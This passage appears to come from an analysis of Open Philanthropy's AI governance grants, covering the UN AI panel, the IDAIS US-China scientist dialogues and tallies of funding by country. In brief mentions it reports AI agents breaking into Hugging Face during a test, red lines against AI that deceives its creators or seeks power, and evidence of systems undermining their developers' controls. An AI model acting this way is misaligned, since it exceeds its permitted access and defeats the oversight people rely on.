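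The Compact left open how the panel would work. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) addresses this question. It grew out of a workshop held by Carnegie and the Oxford Martin initiative, and its 24 co-authors include Maxime Stauffer and Konrad Seifert of the Simon Institute. The paper came out between Carnegie's two grants, and Sheehan was not a co-author, so it should not be counted as a result of either grant.

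Pouget and colleagues thought that one report could not be both fast and acceptable to every government. In the IPCC, representatives of 195 governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. This makes it harder for them to dismiss the findings later, but a full report takes five to seven years. The paper therefore recommended that governments help to write a broad UN report on AI, while independent scientists outside the UN publish a narrower one each year on the risks of the most advanced systems. Pouget and colleagues warned that a UN report written by scientists alone might cover those risks less fully and still lack the political support that comes from involving governments.

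Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations on the details in 2025. They invited comments in February, published a first draft in March and revised it several times. The Simon Institute published a report on the design of the panel and the Dialogue, ran workshops for the negotiators and advised some officials privately. It also taught courses on AI governance for UN missions in New York, in English and French, and gave briefings in Geneva. Digital Watch's profile *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance* lists these activities, and appears to rely on the institute's own account. The training could have mattered most to small countries, whose missions may not have an AI specialist.

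In the negotiations, developing countries wanted governments to give the panel some guidance and to have a larger part in nominating its experts, while richer countries opposed any such influence, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The General Assembly adopted the final text by consensus on 26 August 2025. It set up the panel, with 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity, and a dialogue open to governments, companies, researchers and civil society.

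The result only partly matches what Pouget and colleagues recommended. The UN panel covers the benefits of AI as well as the risks, as they wanted, and the International AI Safety Report continues separately. But the panel works independently of governments and reports every year, so it looks more like the body they wanted to keep outside the UN. This comparison is an imperfect test of the Simon Institute's influence, because co-authors did not necessarily agree with every point, and the institute made its own recommendations the following year.

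Many others also tried to influence the text. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC, 2025) proposed changes to individual clauses of the first draft. Three researchers published their own design, *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025), through the Oxford Martin initiative. Ryan Nabil, of an American taxpayers' group, argued for a narrower UN role in *How the UN Can Play a Constructive but Limited Role*. In June, Global Partners Digital warned in *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) that the talks were drifting away from human rights and transparency.

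The Simon Institute trained diplomats and gave them a worked-out design to consider, but it did not come up with the idea of the panel. Digital Watch's profile does not attribute any wording in the resolution to the institute. Finding out whether it changed the text would require comparing its proposals with the successive drafts and asking the negotiators why they made each change.

### Is the UN too slow and too weak?

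American support for the panel lasted less than six months. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against, as Desmarais (2026) reported for Euronews. At the Geneva meeting in July, a White House adviser spoke mainly about adopting AI and economic growth. A UN body can do little about the leading American companies if the US government does not want it to.

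The panel may also be too slow. Its first report estimated that the length of the software tasks AI agents can complete doubles every four to seven months, so that length could double two or three times before the next report. The Dialogue doesn't meet any more often. Soon after its first session, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, and the Dialogue had no power to investigate.

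Many governments also want something different from what Open Philanthropy wanted. In the consultations before the Geneva meeting, governments ranked help with building their own AI capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes the meeting largely in terms of the gap between the AI superpowers and everyone else. A funder worried about catastrophe could pay for years of UN diplomacy in which most of the discussion is about access to chips.

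Stauffer argues that the alternatives to the UN leave most countries out. In *Interview with Maxime Stauffer* (2026), published by the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at Fudan University in Shanghai, he said that wealthy countries largely drive the AI summits, the G7 process and the OECD's work. He thinks the UN is a more legitimate place to build what is missing, including a way to verify that developers follow safety rules, but he conceded that most UN member states have no tradition of governing advanced technology.

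There is some evidence that the UN's work can change what governments discuss. Several participants in a private discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised thought the panel's report had extended the UN's attention beyond capacity building to safety and security. Others found the Geneva meeting too abstract. Chatham House's *Can the UN’s new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) described the new arrangements as "mostly powerless" but capable of setting important agendas.

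The better argument for early grants is that governments in a hurry tend to use existing plans. The Nunn-Lugar programme, Muehlhauser's example of successful philanthropy, depended on research that was ready when the Soviet Union broke up. Similarly, on a smaller scale, experts had proposed a body like the UN panel two years before states agreed on its terms. If a serious AI accident made the United States and China want common rules, diplomats who already understood audits and incident reports could negotiate faster.

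So far, however, states have accepted the least demanding proposals. They agreed to commission reports and hold meetings, but neither new body can audit a developer. At about $730,000 a year, the Simon Institute grant would be a reasonable bet even if it had only a small chance of helping with something stronger. The case for a much larger programme at the UN is weaker while the United States opposes it, and would weaken further if the General Assembly let the Dialogue lapse after its second session.

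### Grants for work in other countries

Governments can also act on AI without an international agreement. Open Philanthropy supported such national work in Australia through Good Ancestors, a charity that promotes policies to reduce catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy's *Good Ancestors Policy Global Catastrophic Risks Advocacy* records two grants totalling $582,000 over two years, though the funder later gave the total as $580,236. Good Ventures lists one grant of $522,036, which is probably the larger of the two.

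These grants are explicitly for advocacy, unlike the published grants to British think tanks. Good Ancestors' chief executive spent 15 years in the Australian public service, including senior jobs in catastrophic risk and cyber security, and has worked as a political adviser. In an appeal for money on Manifund, *Good Ancestor Australia again*, the charity said such work is hard to fund because of Australian charity law and a lack of major donors. A foreign grant of this size could therefore make a large difference to whether the work happens, but the grant descriptions report no results.

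He is also on the board or advisory board of Global Shield, which promotes policies against all kinds of global catastrophe. Open Philanthropy's *Virtue AI NeurIPS Prizes* lists, among other grants, two to Global Shield totalling $2.32 million over two years, more than the Simon Institute received. The table omits these grants because the description does not specify how much of the work concerns AI or which governments it is meant to influence.

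Only two grants in the table mention Latin America or went to a group working there. Both went to the Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, a Spanish-speaking group that studies catastrophic risks. The $110,000 grant covers both Latin America and the EU, but Open Philanthropy did not say how much was for each. The larger grant pays for AI Risk Explorer, a website that collects information on possible AI disasters. Open Philanthropy hoped the site would help policymakers make better decisions, but officials in any country can use it, so the grant is not specifically for Latin American policy.

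## Dialogue with China and research on Chinese AI policy

The United States and China dominate AI computing, so an agreement between their governments could cover most frontier development without a UN vote. Open Philanthropy's known grants for work on the US-China rivalry total about $1.6 million, excluding Carnegie's project under Matt Sheehan. Nearly three-quarters went to the Safe AI Forum, a charity that brings Chinese and Western scientists together, and the rest went to Stanford University.

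### How a Track II dialogue works

Official talks are called Track I. In a Track II dialogue, scientists, academics, company staff and former officials from rival states meet as private individuals. Track 1.5 meetings also include serving officials, who attend unofficially. Because nobody speaks for a government, participants can try out ideas their governments have not approved, and the governments can ignore those ideas without embarrassment. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) suggested that such meetings could spread good safety practices and prepare the way for new international institutions.

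A university, think tank or charity usually convenes the meeting, choosing a subject, finding partners and inviting people whom officials in their own countries might listen to. Organisers commonly ask everyone not to reveal who said what. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series run by the Safe AI Forum, publishes its final statements, the signatories' names and a short account of each programme. Outsiders can see what the participants agreed on, but not which proposals they argued over and dropped.

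At the Venice meeting in September 2024, participants spent the first day on early-warning thresholds, national AI safety institutes, international institutions and ways to verify promises, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. These discussions became the basis of a joint statement, which the scientists presented on the second day, when policymakers joined them to discuss how governments might act on it. IDAIS publishes its statements in English and Chinese. The translation needs care because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security.

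The usual precedent for this kind of dialogue is the Pugwash conferences, where Western and Soviet scientists began meeting in 1957 to discuss nuclear weapons. Some advised their governments, and they discussed test bans and missile defence years before the treaties on those subjects. Historians disagree about how much the conferences contributed. The comparison is weaker for AI because governments owned nuclear weapons, while private companies own most of the leading AI models and keep the details from each other as well as from foreign states.

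### The Safe AI Forum and its grants

Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the first IDAIS meeting in October 2023. Bengio and Yao have won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, and Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu, founded an AI institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing. FAR.AI, an American AI safety research group, organised the event with CHAI and the Ditchley Foundation, according to FAR.AI's *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023).

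The Safe AI Forum began that year as a project under FAR.AI's legal status. It had become an independent nonprofit by May 2025 (*Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI*, 2025). Its head, Fynn Heide, previously researched Chinese AI policy at GovAI.

Open Philanthropy recommended two grants to the forum, totaling $1,167,513, for "its work on AI policy". The description gives no dates, but Open Philanthropy listed the grants beside GovAI's $2.5 million grant of October 2024, so they probably date from around then. If so, they came too late to pay for the early meetings in advance, and Open Philanthropy deserves more credit for the later ones in Shanghai and London. Some of the money may also have paid for research. According to MATS's *Safe AI Forum*, a page for prospective research fellows, the forum's staff develop proposals for international agreements and study how countries could verify them.

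### Five meetings and what they agreed

| Place | Date | Signatories | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford | October 2023 | 19 | Coordinated global action on AI safety research and governance |
| Beijing | March 2024 | 24 | Red lines that no developer should cross |
| Venice | September 2024 | 31 | Emergency agreements, proof of safety and research on verification |
| Shanghai | July 2025 | 32 | Safeguards against AI systems that deceive people |
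| London | April 2026 | – | Joint prevention of AI-enabled cyber and biological attacks |

The first meeting took place shortly before the Bletchley summit. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, dates it to 18–20 October. IDAIS gives 31 October, which is probably when it published the meeting's statement. The signatories included Karine Perset, an OECD official, and Sana Khareghani, a former head of the British government's AI office. The statement called coordinated action "critical" to prevent uncontrolled development from posing unacceptable risks.

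In Beijing the participants agreed on more specific red lines. They wanted to ban the development of AI systems that could copy or improve themselves without human help, seek power, deceive their creators, or help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner; Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister; and the chief executive of Zhipu AI, a leading Chinese developer. The next day the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads.

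The Venice meeting, which the Safe AI Forum held with the Berggruen Institute, an American think tank, dealt with enforcement. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* proposed requiring developers to show their own countries' authorities that a system would not cross the red lines. An international body could later set standards for checking this, and countries could make market access conditional on meeting them. The statement also called for incident reporting and contingency plans. One signatory, Sebastian Hallensleben, chaired JTC 21, the European standards committee.

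The Shanghai meeting was about deception. Its hosts were the Safe AI Forum, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute (where Yao is dean) and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The participants pointed to evidence that some systems already had the "capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' controls. They asked governments to require safety tests and monitoring, and proposed an international body to help verify compliance with red lines. They also wanted researchers to design systems to be safe from the start, instead of having safeguards added later. They again took their statement to senior Chinese officials and company executives.

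The London meeting, at the Royal Society on 17–19 April 2026, turned to the threat from criminals, terrorists and lone attackers. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, another of Open Philanthropy's grantees, co-hosted it, according to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). The statement, reproduced in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026), predicted that within a year people with minimal resources would have some cyberattack capabilities that only states had before. It said the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate.

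The statement asked governments and developers to agree on thresholds of cyber capability above which a developer must test a model before release and, if necessary, delay the release. It asked them to write these thresholds into a legal compact. It also asked that trusted defenders receive dangerous models early so that they can fix weaknesses before attackers find them. For biology, it asked developers of freely downloadable models to look for ways to keep the most dangerous knowledge out of the training data, and it called for mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and similar material.

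Two rival governments can accept such measures more easily than a ban on whole types of AI system, because neither wants terrorists to have biological weapons and each can test models at home without letting the other inspect its companies. But the London measures do less to address the main danger discussed at the first meetings, that people might lose control of AI systems.

### Uptake in Beijing and Washington

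IDAIS reported that Chinese officials "expressed enthusiasm" about the Beijing statement. This is weak evidence of influence, because the organisers had an interest in a good reception and did not name the officials or any policy that changed.

Chinese leaders have since used similar language in public. In 2026 Xi Jinping called for measures to "forestall loss of control", according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to stop the development of superintelligence. The *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) also asked countries to ensure that AI always remains under human control. But the MIRI memo traces China's willingness to discuss global AI governance back to at least 2017, six years before the first IDAIS meeting, so Xi could have reached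 these views without IDAIS.

The Shanghai signatures are better evidence that the ideas have reached people with influence. Two signatories, Wei Kai and Hu Naying, work at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under China's industry ministry. Wei runs the academy's AI institute and chairs a working group of an industry alliance. People in such jobs can put an idea into a standard or a briefing for the ministry, although there is no public evidence that either did so after signing.

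Evidence from Washington is even scarcer. The accounts of the first four meetings describe two sessions with senior Chinese officials and none with American ones, though the forum may have briefed Americans privately. The Trump administration would in any case reject the more ambitious proposals, such as an international body that could deny companies access to markets. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

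### Research on the rivalry

Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC) received the other two grants. The first, apparently made in September 2020, was $67,000 to plan possible projects on AI accidents in the context of technology competition, according to Longterm Wiki's *Center for International Security and Cooperation — AI Accident Risk and Technology Competition*. The second, $365,361, was to study scenarios about AI and strategic stability. Nuclear rivals have strategic stability when neither has a reason to strike first. AI could weaken it if, for example, one country believed new software could find all of the other's missile submarines.

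The planning grant seems to have led to the larger one. Neither grant's description mentions China or a publication, so it is hard to say what the research added. Longterm Wiki's *Center for International Security and Cooperation — AI and Strategic Stability* marks its check of the second grant's source as failed, so that grant's amount is less certain than most.

Concordia AI has published reports on AI safety in China and a survey of unofficial dialogues between China and the West. Its founder, Brian Tse, signed the Shanghai statement. Open Philanthropy has no known grant to Concordia, though it may have made one without publishing it. It is unclear who funds Concordia's work. Tse's signature doesn't show that Open Philanthropy does, since people from many organisations with other donors signed the same text.

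### What participants can safely discuss

The main security objection to these dialogues is that American participants could give away something useful. Guest and Williams, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, distinguished two dangers: participants might help a rival build more powerful AI, or they might reveal how powerful their own country's AI already is. For instance, a rival who learned of a weakness in critical infrastructure would know where to attack.

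Guest and Williams assessed topics by whether discussing them requires information that isn't public. They judged the topics in the table to be fairly safe by that test, though each could lead participants into something more sensitive.

| Subject | Lower-risk topics | What could still leak |
|---|---|---|
| Company practices | Lessons from risk assessments, outside audits and safety frameworks | News that a company has begun testing for a danger may suggest that its models pose it |
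| National regulation | Lessons from each country's rules, such as whether to have one regulator or several | A country's strategy, or dangers seen in unreleased models |
| International rules | New institutions and red lines | Evidence from unreleased models |
| Spread of AI to third countries | Norms for publishing research, or a body like the nuclear inspectorate | Details of how companies protect their models from theft |
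| Causes of catastrophe | Published research on accidents and misuse | A focus on cyberattacks may suggest that one side has seen new cyber capabilities |
| Technical safety methods | Preventing AI systems from seeking power, detecting unusual behaviour, and managing how systems interact | Methods that also make a model more useful |
| Safety tests | Rules for testing, and tests of whether a model could evade oversight | Details that reveal a model's design or training data |

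The technical methods are the hardest case. Training a model on human feedback makes it both safer and more useful, so explaining the technique to a rival could help the rival compete. Guest and Williams preferred subjects like the interaction of several AI systems, where research is less likely to make any one system more capable. Their example of a failure caused by such interaction is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms sent American share prices plunging. No developer can prevent these failures alone, because they can involve many companies' systems.

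The public summaries suggest that IDAIS has mostly kept to subjects on this list. The London statement describes dangerous capabilities in general terms and gives no technical details of any model. However, Sam Bowman, a signatory in Venice and Shanghai, works at Anthropic, and company employees may know things about unreleased models, which a safe agenda protects only if they keep to it. No known leak has come from an IDAIS meeting, but a participant who learned a secret would have good reason to keep quiet about it.

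The paper also leaves out espionage against people who travel to a meeting. An organiser could reduce that danger by, for example, asking participants to leave their work laptops at home or holding the meeting in a third country. IDAIS has held three of its five meetings in Britain and Italy.

### Whether the right people take part

Another objection is that Chinese participants have too little influence. Ministers may never read a statement signed by a professor who worries about AI. Senior Chinese academics with good official contacts are also unlikely to contradict the government in public, so their signatures may be weak evidence of what they would say in private.

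Part of the answer is in the lists of signatories, which include the industry ministry's researchers, a former vice foreign minister and the heads or senior staff of Zhipu AI, ByteDance and StepFun. But nobody in the first four lists names DeepSeek or Alibaba, two of China's leading developers, as their employer. Similarly, Bowman is the only signatory listed as an employee of a leading American developer, and no serving American official appears. Doubts about the Chinese participants' influence should therefore also apply to the Americans.

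Official talks do not always bring together the right people either. At the May 2024 talks on AI in Geneva, the United States sent technical experts, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* called this "a mismatch". Meetings between scientists at least bring together people who understand the same subject. Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) argued that such meetings can also make the subject less political and build a shared understanding of the science. Scientists' meetings are therefore more likely to produce a sensible definition or test than a decision to adopt one.

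### The political risk for grantees

Some American policymakers complain that the US has to make concessions to China just to get a meeting. Guest and Williams noted that these policymakers could remain sceptical even if every topic were safe to discuss. A think tank that relies on goodwill in Congress may not want its name on a statement alongside Chinese officials' advisers. The association could also embarrass Open Philanthropy's other grantees, who had no say in the grant to the Safe AI Forum.

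The Trump administration's talks with China have made this charge easier to answer, since a grantee can now say that it is working on a subject the president has raised with Xi. But the same officials who support dialogue also call Chinese models dangerous and want American companies to stay ahead, so grantees could become vulnerable again if attitudes in Washington change. There is little public evidence so far that the charge has harmed grantees, and the accounts of the Safe AI Forum's history include no congressional inquiry or lost partner.

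The forum's independence from FAR.AI may help a little, because FAR.AI's technical researchers no longer share a legal entity with the China work. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023) had earlier offered organisers advice based on past events and the literature on Track II diplomacy. Heide was at GovAI at the time, so Open Philanthropy's support for GovAI may have contributed to dialogue with China before Open Philanthropy made any known grant to the forum.

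### Dialogue and the democracies' lead

In their 2025 essay, Berger and Oehlsen wanted democracies to keep their lead in AI, but they also valued research on international coordination. They did not explain how to choose when the two aims conflict.

Cooperating with China on AI safety often doesn't conflict with keeping an American lead. China can screen orders for synthetic DNA without catching up with American developers, and a warning about an AI accident need not reveal how to build a better model. A lead may even make caution easier, because a country well ahead of its rival can delay a model for testing and remain in front. If two countries are nearly level, each may fear losing the lead by delaying.

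Limits on development itself do create a conflict between preventing catastrophe and preserving the democracies' lead. The Beijing red lines would prohibit systems that can improve themselves without human help. Such a ban would restrict the most advanced developers first, and most of them are American. China would give up less at the start and might catch up while those developers waited. Someone who cared only about catastrophe might accept this if inspectors could verify the ban, but someone committed to the democracies' lead would find it much harder to accept.

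Open Philanthropy has not said publicly which aim it would choose. Its grants to the Safe AI Forum probably came before the essay, so they don't show how it would weigh the two aims now. Either aim can justify the grants as long as the forum works on accidents and misuse.

The essay may also make the dialogue harder. A Chinese participant who reads it could reasonably ask whether the funder wants safety or a permanent Chinese disadvantage. The forum can reply that scientists write the IDAIS statements and that its donors do not have to agree with them. That reply would be more convincing if some of the forum's money came from outside the United States.

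### The official channel

*Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) points out that the US and Chinese governments held no official AI talks for more than two years after the Geneva meeting in 2024. Trump and Xi agreed to resume talks when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Both governments were worried about terrorists and criminal gangs, according to SCMP's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms*.

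Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that the first talks took place in the United States in September, as part of a round of trade negotiations. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the talks. On 25 September, after Xi's state visit to Washington, the White House announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. China confirmed both the next day. The texts quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) differ mainly in vocabulary, because the Trump administration now calls AI "super intelligence".

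In November, Bessent added that he expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", the Russian state news agency Sputnik reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI. But no written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, so neither side has committed itself to a definition of human involvement. Trump also said that both countries wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", as Frudd reported in *Bessent* (2026).

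The two countries continued to compete throughout. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the governments had set the next round of AI talks for 27 November. It is unclear whether that meeting took place or produced anything.

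The channel resembles some of what IDAIS had asked for. The Venice statement called for incident reporting in 2024, and the London statement asked the two countries to coordinate and to test models before release. The London statement also came only a month before Trump and Xi agreed to talk. But incident reporting and testing were common proposals by then, and IDAIS was one of several unofficial dialogues. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University had long run their own on AI and security. NTI and CACDA, another pair of American and Chinese organisations, had published their *Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity and Responsible AI-Biotechnology Innovation* (2026) in February. In July, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, which gave governments a separate reason to want an incident channel.

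A direct link is also harder to establish because the treasury secretary and a vice-premier responsible for trade lead the talks, while the scientists' closest known contacts are in universities, technology companies and research institutes. No public account of the official channel mentions the Safe AI Forum. A claim of influence would need better evidence, such as a draft that borrowed wording from an IDAIS text or an official who recalled using one.

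Funded dialogue may be more useful now that the channel exists. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warned that leaders' support would produce "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies could evaluate models, define thresholds and follow up on agreements. The two governments still have to decide which incidents are serious enough to report and how much technical detail to share. The Safe AI Forum's staff already study incidents in which AI systems act against their developers' intentions. Scientists from both countries could work out a common definition without waiting for the next round of trade talks.

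## How the money was divided between the United States and elsewhere

Open Philanthropy's published grants up to mid-2025 show no growth in the share of AI governance money going to American groups, which is evidence against a turn towards Washington after 2022. American groups already had most of the money by 2019, and the sums going abroad rose sharply after 2022. But the record has large gaps, and most of them probably involve grants to American groups.

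### A partial count

Good Ventures' *Grants Database* lists more than 2,000 grants with the topic, date and amount of each. It has no column for the country whose policy a grant is meant to influence, and it puts governance grants under the same heading as technical research. Anyone who wants separate totals for the United States and elsewhere therefore has to classify the grants by hand.

The table below shows how the money in 38 published entries was divided between the United States and elsewhere, using records available in early December 2026. An entry counts if it is worth at least $200,000 and pays for work on AI policy or standards, or for training people to do such work. General support for a policy institute counts in full, even if some of it may pay for work on other subjects. A multi-year grant also counts in full, in the year of the award. Undated grants go in the same period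 as the grants next to them in the funder's lists. The table groups grantees by where they are based, and amounts are in millions of dollars, rounded.

| Period | United States | UK | EU | Elsewhere | Total | Share outside the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2019 | 55.0 | – | – | – | 55.0 | – |
| 2020–2022 | 57.8 | 3.0 | 0.4 | – | 61.3 | 6% |
| 2023–June 2025 | 13.3 | 24.2 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 42.5 | 69% |
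| July 2025–2025 end | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| 2026 so far | – | – | – | – | – | – |

A dash means that the count contains no grant, though Open Philanthropy may still have spent money. For example, it paid for Allan Dafoe's governance research at Oxford in 2018, but the list that records the grant gives no amount.

The 38 entries total $158.8 million, about 35% of the more than $450 million Open Philanthropy had put into its whole AI programme by May 2025. They cover a larger but unknown share of its governance funding. Coverage is far worse after that date. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* found about $400 million in public AI grants for 2025 alone, while the entries that certainly date from 2025 total only $12 million. It expected the total to reach $1 billion in 2026. Nobody appears to have published a breakdown by country for either year.

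### Washington's lead before 2022

The American total for 2015–2019 comes from a single grant. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* describes the grant, which provided $55 million over five years to start the centre, known as CSET. Its first director, Jason Matheny, had run the US intelligence services' research agency. CSET planned to brief policymakers, follow technology in countries of interest to American officials, and prepare people for government jobs. Open Philanthropy said the grant was large partly because a new centre needs a long commitment. It also worried that CSET might draw attention to AI too early and lead to harmful regulation.

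By March 2019 Open Philanthropy had given a little over $110 million to AI work of every kind, according to Inside Philanthropy's *Important But Neglected*. CSET, at Georgetown, therefore accounted for about half. The other half included all the funding for technical research, so governance work in Britain cannot have received nearly as much as CSET.

CSET received two more grants in 2021, one of $8 million and one of $38.9 million over three years. Its three grants total $101.9 million, more than three times the total of all the grants in the table to groups outside the United States.

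One very large recipient can distort a total, so the number of grants matters too. Muehlhauser's list of governance grants up to 2020 has 37 entries, each with his guess at the share that paid for governance. He guessed over 90% for 22 of them. Of these, 18 went to American organisations or researchers, two went to Oxford, one went to the World Economic Forum in Switzerland, and one paid for scholarships. He guessed less than 35% for another 11 grants, seven of which went to Oxford or to the British careers charity 80,000 Hours. The table leaves out such mixed grants, so it understates how much early governance money reached Britain. Even so, the United States had a clear lead in both dollars and number of grants years before 2022.

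### More money abroad after 2022

Grants to groups outside the United States rose from $3.4 million in 2020–2022 to $29.3 million between 2023 and June 2025. GovAI received $12.7 million of that, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative received $5.4 million. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience received $5.1 million, according to Good Ventures' *Showing grants tagged "Potential Risks from Advanced AI"*.

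The foreign share is much less certain. The table's figure of 69% is almost certainly too high, because the table covers American grants less fully than foreign ones. GovAI's $3 million is its only entry from 2023. The table includes a $6 million grant to RAND, an American research organisation that Matheny now runs, but not the amount of an earlier RAND grant, from July 2024, that Open Philanthropy mentions. It also has no figure for the Horizon fellowships, which place people with technical knowledge in US government offices. Another $16 million in American grants, less than three times the $6 million RAND grant, would be enough to put the United States back in front.

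For the foreign share to fall back to 6%, American groups would have had to receive about $490 million for governance in two and a half years, more than Open Philanthropy had reported for its entire AI programme since 2015. The true foreign share in 2020–2022 was probably higher than 6%, since Oxford also received mixed grants then. The share had probably still risen by mid-2025, but by much less than the table suggests.

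The programme's running total provides a rough check on the table. It was more than $370 million in May 2024, according to Open Philanthropy, and grew by about $80 million over the following year. About $22 million of the foreign grants in the table seem to date from that year, and the chief executive later said that technical safety research received $46 million in calendar year 2024. Subtracting both from the $80 million leaves roughly $12 million for American governance work, close to the table's American total of $13.3 million. The periods do not match exactly and the totals are rounded, so this is only weak evidence that any large American grants missing from the table date from 2023 or from after mid-2025, or were never published.

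The result also depends on which years a multi-year grant is assigned to. CSET's five-year grant ran until the start of 2024 and its three-year grant until about August of that year, so CSET could still spend much of this money while the British grants were growing. Spreading only these two grants evenly over their terms would move $31.5 million into the period from 2023 to June 2025 and raise the American share for that period from 31% to about 60%. American groups may therefore still have had more money to spend than groups elsewhere, even though most of the new published commitments went abroad.

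### Whose policy a grant is meant to influence

The next table sorts the same grants by the government or institution that each grantee mainly tries to influence, which may not be in the country where the grantee is based. Amounts are again in millions of dollars.

| Period | US policy | Other countries' or international policy | Several governments, or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2019 | 55.0 (100%) | – | – |
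| 2020–2022 | 54.3 (89%) | 1.0 (2%) | 5.9 (10%) |
| 2023–June 2025 | 10.9 (26%) | 12.0 (28%) | 19.7 (46%) |

The Carnegie Endowment is in Washington, but its two grants are counted outside the United States because they paid for research on international governance. The grant to the Safe AI Forum, which runs the dialogues with Chinese scientists, is also counted outside the United States. It is harder to classify because Open Philanthropy described its purpose only as "AI policy". These choices shift only $1.6 million in the latest period, or 4% of the total.

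GovAI affects the split much more, because it advises officials in Britain, Brussels and Washington. Its grants make up 30% of the money in the latest period. Longterm Wiki's *Centre for the Governance of AI — General Support (2020)* records that the 2020 grant went through BERI, so that grant would be American in a count by payment recipient. GovAI does not publish its spending by country, so all its grants are in the last column of the table.

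The American share since 2023 is between 26% and 72%, depending on how much of the money in that column paid for work on American policy. The published descriptions cannot narrow this range much, because most of that money was general support.

The split also depends on which grants count as governance. Both tables leave out the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Epoch AI, which study trends in AI without working mainly on any one government's policy. Muehlhauser classed an earlier MIT grant as more than 90% governance, so there is a good case for including them. Open Philanthropy listed $3.6 million for MIT and $4.1 million for Epoch in what appears to be early 2025. Including those grants raises American-based groups' share in the latest period from 31% to 42%. Also including the ERA and Pivotal fellowships in Britain, which the tables omit because the fellowships cover more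 than policy, would lower it to about 39%.

### What the published record omits

Some grants appear online before their final amounts do. Open Philanthropy first listed a technical grant to the University of Texas with no amount, and a later list showed $1.65 million. Anyone adding up the first list would have counted it as zero. Amounts can also change after publication, as GovAI's 2023 grant did. Late publication makes the most recent period look smaller than it was, but does not obviously distort the split between countries.

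Labels also make the grants harder to count. Longterm Wiki's *GovAI — General Support (February 2025)* lists $3 million for GovAI under global catastrophic risks, although Open Philanthropy listed it under AI. Longterm Wiki does the same with GovAI's $441,613 field-building grant, so a search for AI grants there would miss both and understate the money going to Britain. Similarly, Good Ventures' *Showing grants tagged "Global Catastrophic Risks"* includes $400,000 for AI governance work by the Effective Institutions Project. The tables omit that grant, like those to Global Shield, because its entry does not name a government that the work was meant to influence.

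Money from other donors is probably a bigger omission, though its size is disputed. In November 2024 Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog, wrote on the EA Forum that Open Philanthropy regularly advised more than 20 other philanthropists on catastrophic risks and had helped to move tens of millions of dollars of their money in the past year. He was trying to correct what he saw as misconceptions about which projects could get funding.

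Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had supported, thought this account was too optimistic. He estimated that Good Ventures provided at least 95% of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced, and expected this to continue. Muehlhauser replied that this was untrue, "including specifically for my team", but gave no percentage. Habryka then offered to bet that Good Ventures' share was above 90% in 2024, excluding money that other donors would have given without Open Philanthropy's advice. He conceded that the figure could be substantially lower for AI governance, which he knew less about.

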